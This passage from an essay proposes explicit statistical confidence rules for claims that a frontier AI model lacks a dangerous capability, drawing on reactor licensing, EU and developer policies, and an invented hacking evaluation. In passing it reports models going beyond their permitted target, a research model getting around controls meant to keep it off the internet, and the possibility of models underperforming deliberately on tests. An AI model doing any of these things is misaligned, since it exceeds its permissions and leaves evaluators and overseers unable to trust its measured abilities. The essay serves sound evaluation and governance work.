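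Forecasts have already been checked in this way. On January 14, 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest 50 percent horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours at the median, 15 hours at the 20th percentile and 40 hours at the 80th. Within weeks, METR had measured about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and Cotra, who now works at METR, called the forecast much too conservative. By November, METR had measured about a work week for GPT-6 Astra. If that means 40 hours, it matches Cotra's 80th percentile, although METR used a different set of tasks.

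The forecast for models working without written reasoning was less accurate. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers who later tested Astra predicted that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Their best guess for Astra is already 15 to 40 minutes. These forecasts concern future models, so they do not directly test an upper limit for an existing one. But both forecasts were too low, and a safety margin has to cover errors in that direction.

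Field evidence could provide a second check. The internal task records that Naam used are valuable because they come from actual use, but they were not designed to test a stated prediction. They suggest that benchmarks overstate how well agents do ordinary research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's own account of its records, also tracks code changes, experiments and researchers' opinions, which could show whether a higher success rate speeds up research.

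METR examined Anthropic's field evidence in more depth for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), with extensive access to internal information. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's staff found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The assessment is probably better informed than any benchmark, but other researchers cannot repeat it the way they can repeat the analysis of METR's public data.

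Incidents are harder to use because nobody records the attacks that failed, so they show what a model did under real conditions but give no success rate. They can still expose gaps in a test and be turned into repeatable tests. After the breach at the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. This evaluation measures a model's conduct more than its ability, and a result of zero can support an upper limit on the rate only if the number of attempts is known.

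Controlled trials with people would be the most direct check on claims about novices. The developer would use automated tests to predict how many participants should succeed with the model's help, then recruit people to try. If far more succeeded than predicted, the automated tests would be a poor substitute for human trials. Because the participants would be doing a harmless task instead of making a weapon, an accurate prediction would support the method without fully validating it. Small-scale reactor experiments support a simulation code in much the same way.

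### Whether the errors can be bounded

One argument for optimism is that many errors matter less on an exponential trend. ErnestScribbler found that different treatments of the human times changed METR's doubling time by less than 10 percent, even when they changed the horizons a great deal. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a shared error of a factor of 2.3 moves the date when models reach a given level by only a little over four months. Even the gap between the central estimate for Opus 4.6 and the top of its interval equals about nine months of growth at that rate. A government planning for the next few years can tolerate errors of this size.

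The trend is less reassuring to a developer deciding whether to release a particular model, but the developer may have other grounds for confidence. If the model fails tasks much easier than the dangerous one, at several budgets and with several scaffolds, and the best outside teams cannot improve the result much, only a very large error would overturn the conclusion that the model cannot do the dangerous task. Field data also suggest that some tests overstate the danger. Nuclear engineers, too, worked with imperfect knowledge and added corrections for the defects they knew about.

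The opposing argument is that the known corrections come from situations unlike the one that matters. An engineer who adds 106°F for an effect of steam has measurements of that effect and an equation that connects it to the plant. An AI tester who adds a margin for elicitation has a few comparisons from coding and puzzles, in which the effect of elicitation on the odds varies by a factor of almost 200. An attacker may also find a technique that none of the comparisons included, and can share it with others.

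Combining these uncertainties is also difficult. A tester who used weak tools may also have stopped the runs too early and chosen tasks that suited those tools. All three errors would lower the measured ability, so treating them as independent would make the margin too small. Using the worst-case value for each uncertainty avoids this problem but can produce a limit that no useful model could meet.

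The optimistic case seems stronger for models that are clearly weak and for claims that cover a stated budget and a few months. It is much weaker for the leading models of late 2026, which have saturated many of the available tests. For them, a developer often has neither a task that the model reliably fails nor a record of how far later users exceeded earlier limits, so even a very large margin is a guess.

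## What an explicit confidence rule for AI would contain

A confidence rule for AI would have to specify more than two percentages. In reactor licensing, the regulator chooses the accident, the quantity and the limit before an analyst starts work, whereas an AI developer usually chooses all three itself. The draft clause below fixes these choices along with the percentages. It is inferred from reactor practice, not quoted from any regulator or developer.

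### A model clause

A developer may claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Before testing, it names the quantity it will measure and the highest acceptable value.
2. It describes the population of tests in writing, and an outside body draws the sample at random.
3. The results show, with 95 percent confidence, that the model fails in at least 95 percent of that population.
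4. For anything a misuser could choose, the testers use the choice most helpful to the misuser, within a stated budget.
5. The testers spend at least a stated amount of time and money on elicitation.
6. The developer freezes the model before the draw. The result covers only that version and expires on a stated date.
7. The developer registers the sample size, the number of successes allowed and the stopping rule before the first run.
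8. It reports every run, including those that broke down, and every earlier attempt at the test.
9. If the claim covers several capabilities, the model passes a separate test for each.
10. If the model does not pass, the developer treats it as having the capability, even if the result was inconclusive.

The misuser's budget limits which methods count, so nobody has to rule out an attacker with unlimited money. The minimum effort required of testers stops a developer from passing a model because its own staff barely tried. The outside draw and the advance registration stop a developer from sampling again until the model passes.

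The condition on several capabilities matters because AI poses several kinds of danger. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a legislative proposal, would require developers to test for four categories of risk, including biological weapons, offensive cyber operations and loss of control of AI systems. As with tests of several methods, requiring a pass in every category does not mean that each test needs a higher confidence level.

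Requiring a model to pass every test makes a safe model more likely to fail. A safe model with a 90 percent chance of passing each of four independent tests would pass all four only 66 percent of the time. A developer might instead publish a measured upper limit for each capability. To be 95 percent confident that all four limits are right, it would need 98.75 percent confidence in each.

Testing abilities separately can also miss dangers that come from combining them. A model might persuade an employee to reveal a password and then need only modest hacking skill. Testers can allow for this by counting any route to the harmful result as a success.

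### One evaluation from plan to verdict

Suppose a developer wants to claim that its model cannot break into a small company's network without human help. The numbers in this example are invented. The harmful result is the model reading a marked file on the company's main server. The attacker is one person with basic technical training who wants a particular company's data and can spend $2,000 on computing. Each attempt costs $200, so the attacker can make ten attempts, which together count as one campaign.

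The figure of merit is the share of campaigns in which at least one attempt succeeds. Counting campaigns allows for an attacker who keeps trying and avoids assuming that ten attempts on the same network are independent. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) mentions weapons-related results reported in a similar form, "pass@5", which counts a success if any of five attempts succeeds.

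The developer sets the highest acceptable success rate at 10 percent. Outsiders have at most doubled the odds of success on such tasks in the six months after past releases. The developer tests against a limit of 5 percent, because doubling the odds would raise a 5 percent rate to 9.5 percent. The result expires after six months.

Several contractors build a private pool of 400 networks from a written description of small companies' systems. The network can be drawn at random because the attacker has a fixed target. The claim would therefore not cover an attacker willing to rob any company.

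Three teams then spend six weeks and $100,000 looking for the best way to use the model, working on practice networks outside the pool. Two methods do about equally well. One gives the model a standard set of hacking tools, and the other adds a second copy of the model that reviews its plans. The developer decides to test both, and the model must pass with each.

The developer freezes the model and registers a plan to run 93 campaigns with each method on the same 93 networks. The computing will cost up to $372,000. The plan sorts the possible results for each method as follows.

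| Successful campaigns out of 93 | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Pass: with 95 percent confidence, the rate is at most 5 percent |
| 2 to 8 | Inconclusive |
| 9 or more | Fail: with 95 percent confidence, the rate is above 5 percent |

An outside body draws the networks for the campaigns. The model never succeeds with the standard tools, but it succeeds in three campaigns with the reviewer. The observed success rate with the reviewer is 3.2 percent, below the 5 percent limit, but the 95 percent upper confidence limit is about 8.1 percent, so the result is inconclusive.

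The acceptable rate of 10 percent has to hold after outsiders have had six months to improve on the testers' methods, so 8.1 percent may not be low enough. If those improvements doubled the odds, 8.1 percent would become about 15 percent.

The registered plan also requires a follow-up to any success. In all three successful campaigns, the model exploited a backup program that stored a password in a readable file. The testers give the model a hint about this mistake and test it on 20 new networks drawn from the pool. The model breaks into 11 of them, so with 95 percent confidence its success rate with the hint is at least about 35 percent. An attacker could learn about this mistake too, so the verdict changes from inconclusive to failed.

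If the hint had not helped, the verdict would have stayed inconclusive and the developer would still have had to treat the model as capable. The developer could not have drawn another 93 networks, because the registered plan had already used the full 5 percent risk of a false pass. It could have added safeguards, or changed the model, tested the new version and reported both results.

### Confidence wording in current rules and policies

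The existing text closest to the draft clause is the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code for general-purpose AI, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). It addresses most of the same topics but omits the statistics.

| Part of the draft clause | Corresponding provision in the EU code |
|---|---|
| Limit | "Measurable" risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached |
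| Coverage and confidence | No numerical level; risk estimates may be "quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative" |
| Misuser's choices | Elicitation that matches what relevant misusers could do |
| Elicitation effort | "State-of-the-art" methods and adequate time, with 20 business days given as an example |
| Allowance for other errors | An "appropriate" safety margin that considers weak elicitation and later improvements |
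| Registered sample size | No requirement in the appendix on model evaluations |
| Reporting | All relevant results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation |
| No pass | The developer proceeds only if it determines that the risks are acceptable |

The EU code gives exact numbers for procedures, such as 20 days and five samples, but not for the strength of the evidence. Five samples can help a reviewer understand a test, but they are a weak check on it. If a reviewer reads five recorded failures and finds them all correctly scored, the share of wrongly scored failures could still be as high as 45 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. The EU's AI Office can ask for more than five samples.

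The code's most statistical phrase, "within a negligible margin of error", appears in its rule for when a developer may skip independent outside evaluation. The new model must be no riskier than an earlier one, which requires, among other things, benchmark scores no higher than the earlier model's within that margin. On a benchmark of 100 questions, two equally able models that each average 50 percent could differ by about 14 points by chance, if their results are independent. Someone has to decide whether a margin that wide is negligible. The code does tell developers to add a wide safety margin for measurement errors.

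It also requires internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, a result must reflect the model and not a flaw in the test, hold outside the test, and be one that others can obtain again. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices that promote all three, from designing an evaluation to documenting it. A confidence level would address only part of internal validity.

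Government guidance on methods mostly covers how to measure well rather than where to set a pass mark. NIST's January 2026 draft recommends that evaluators quantify the uncertainty in their results. A best-practice document on automated evaluations from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for measuring advanced AI, does not cover how evaluators should build their own tests, so it leaves them to choose the population.

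Developers' own policies use similar adjectives. OpenAI will not deploy a model with a High capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. Anthropic asks for a strong argument, and Google for conservative evaluations.

OpenAI went further in September 2026, when it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, staff use and public release. A safety review of both the model and its safeguards precedes each new stage, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold release if the evidence falls short, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The precise figures in that account concern operations,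 such as stopping a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing. The government could block models that present "an unacceptable risk to the public", but the outline doesn't specify what probability of harm would be unacceptable. It does suggest a number for another measure, a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help improve future ones.

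None of these provisions sets a numerical confidence level for the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

### When developers cannot rule a capability out

When in doubt, developers have increasingly assumed the worse answer. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that it was planning as though each new model could pose a "high" risk (Coulton, 2025). The following August, when it could not yet rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its newest model for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It later found that Astra did meet the threshold, which justified the caution. Anthropic's November decision about automated AI research, which was based on a forecast, was similarly cautious.

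This practice puts the burden of proof where the draft clause does, but without a number, nobody outside the company can tell when it applies. A developer could say that it "cannot rule out" a capability after one success in 20 attempts, or after 10,000 failures. Precautions cost money, so the developer has a reason to prefer the reading that requires fewer of them. For example, OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20 percent, according to Constantin.

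Applying full safeguards to every new model can also weaken the incentive to test, because a developer then gains little from paying for 93 campaigns. The important question becomes how well the safeguards work. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* already calls for developers to test them against deliberate attack. The same statistics could put an upper bound on how often attacks succeed, with the attacker again choosing the method.

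A rule that demands strong elicitation should also require testers to contain the model, before the test begins, as though it had the capability, because strong elicitation makes accidents like OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July more likely. According to 日本時事新聞, that breach began during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, when a research model got around the controls meant to keep it off the internet.

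### Arguments for and against fixed numbers

Numbers would make claims easier to compare. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, to assess what 12 companies' frameworks commit them to. Some of that effort is unavoidable because a framework also covers matters such as governance. But if two developers each reported an upper limit on the same population of networks, readers could compare the claims directly.

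A numerical rule also specifies how much a developer has to prove. "Sufficiently minimized" could describe a model that failed all 12 of its tests or one that failed all 5,000. Twelve tests are too few to meet a 5 percent limit at 95 percent confidence. Readers will also notice when a developer that registered 93 campaigns reports only 80.

The most common objection to such a rule is that it suggests false precision. Many readers would take "95 percent confidence" to mean a 95 percent chance that the model is safe. In the invented evaluation, even a clean pass would not have supported any conclusion about larger companies, richer attackers or networks unlike those in the pool.

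Developers can also tune a model to the test. A private pool stops them from training on the networks in it, but they know the written description. They could train the model to do badly on simulated small-company networks while leaving its skill intact elsewhere, or write a description full of unusually well-defended companies. An outside body would therefore have to approve the description as well as draw the sample. The model might also underperform deliberately, which evaluators cannot detect with any sample-size formula.

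A numerical rule may draw attention away from dangers that can't be quantified. A laboratory with a fixed budget might pay for another hundred runs of a hacking test and cancel the open-ended sessions in which experts look for unexpected behavior. The EU code requires such sessions, and a numerical rule would need to ensure that laboratories keep holding them.

Amodei wants a well-defined process for blocking models, to avoid arbitrary and secret judgments. Some critics doubt that the science is ready. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports giving the government the power to block models but expects contested judgment calls to be unavoidable, given the state of risk assessment. Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research than block models at capability thresholds.

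A computing limit doesn't show whether a particular model is dangerous, but it avoids the need to prove what a model cannot do. Amodei's waiting period partly avoids that need too. It would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a regulator would have to compare two models, which can take far fewer tests than ruling out a capability.

These objections are good reasons not to decide a release on a pass alone, but weaker reasons to omit the limit and confidence level. A report of "three successes in 93 campaigns" without them has the same gaps, and readers also can't tell whether the result was good enough.

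### Confidence in the whole argument

A 95/95 result would be one piece of evidence in a safety case, and the other pieces are uncertain too. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify confidence in a whole safety case. They applied Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases, to an argument that a model lacks the ability to cause serious harm through cyberattacks. Their confidence is a degree of belief that the argument supports its conclusion, not the success rate of a sampling procedure as in 95/95.

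The analysis covered a small part of the argument, with seven components that all had to hold. Reaching 95 percent confidence in the conclusion required about 99.3 percent confidence in each component, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. Adding the doubts gives nearly the same answer, since seven doubts of 0.7 percent total 4.9 percent. With only 95 percent confidence in each component, confidence in the conclusion would be about 70 percent.

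Suppose a capability test is one of the seven, and treat its confidence level, roughly, as a degree of belief. Raising it from 95 to 99.3 percent takes 97 failures instead of 59, which a large developer can easily afford. But more runs can't give the developer 99.3 percent confidence that its simulated networks resemble real ones, or that its testers found the best method. Barrett and colleagues expect such high confidence to be very hard to achieve, and even harder for a complete safety case.

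Their calculation assumes that the components are independent and that each is essential. An argument with alternative lines of evidence can justify more confidence. If either of two independent lines would be enough, and each deserves 80 percent confidence, the remaining doubt is 4 percent. For AI, the lines might be failed attacks on test networks and a record of failed attempts by outside teams. These would be less independent than they look if the testers and the outside teams had used similar tools.

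To make the estimates more reproducible, Barrett and colleagues had language models play the experts in a Delphi exercise, a structured procedure for collecting expert estimates. Readers could then see where a probability came from, but not whether it was right, because models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. A more convincing benefit is that putting numbers on doubts exposes weak points in the argument. Barrett and colleagues also recommend that people outside the company look for flaws.

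Barrett and colleagues note that car and aircraft manufacturers have standards that set the amount of safety work for each level of risk. Frontier AI has no equivalent, so developers decide for themselves how much is enough. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* cites ISO 42001 among its influences, but that standard covers how an organization manages AI and does not specify the evidence needed to support a claim about a model.

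### Whether 95 is the right figure

The NRC accepted 95 percent partly because a reactor has other protections, such as its pumps and containment building, that remain in place after the calculation passes. AI developers often use capability tests to decide whether a model needs extra safeguards. If a pass means releasing the model without them, there is much less protection against an error in the test.

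Attacks are also far more common than large pipe breaks. If 200 people a year each mounted one campaign like those in the invented evaluation, a 5 percent success rate would mean ten break-ins a year. Safeguards that stopped 99 percent of the campaigns that would otherwise succeed would reduce that to one every ten years. A 95 percent coverage level might then be defensible for this kind of harm, if the developer kept the safeguards after the model passed the evaluation. The estimate would be too optimistic if the most capable attackers were also the best at evading the safeguards.

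The rule would need to set the confidence level and the permitted success rate separately. Raising the confidence level to 99 percent would take 130 campaigns per method instead of 93, still with one success allowed. That is a modest increase for a model whose weights the developer plans to publish, since the developer could not correct a false pass by withdrawing the model. Lowering the permitted success rate from 5 percent to 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence, would take 473 campaigns.

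For the worst harms, 95 percent coverage is too low. If 200 people a year might try to make a dangerous pathogen, keeping the yearly chance that any of them succeeds below 5 percent would mean keeping each person's chance below about 1 in 3,900. Demonstrating that at 95 percent confidence would take about 11,700 trials without a success. Nobody could run that many month-long laboratory trials with volunteers, so a developer concerned about this threat would have to keep its safeguards in place whatever the capability test found.
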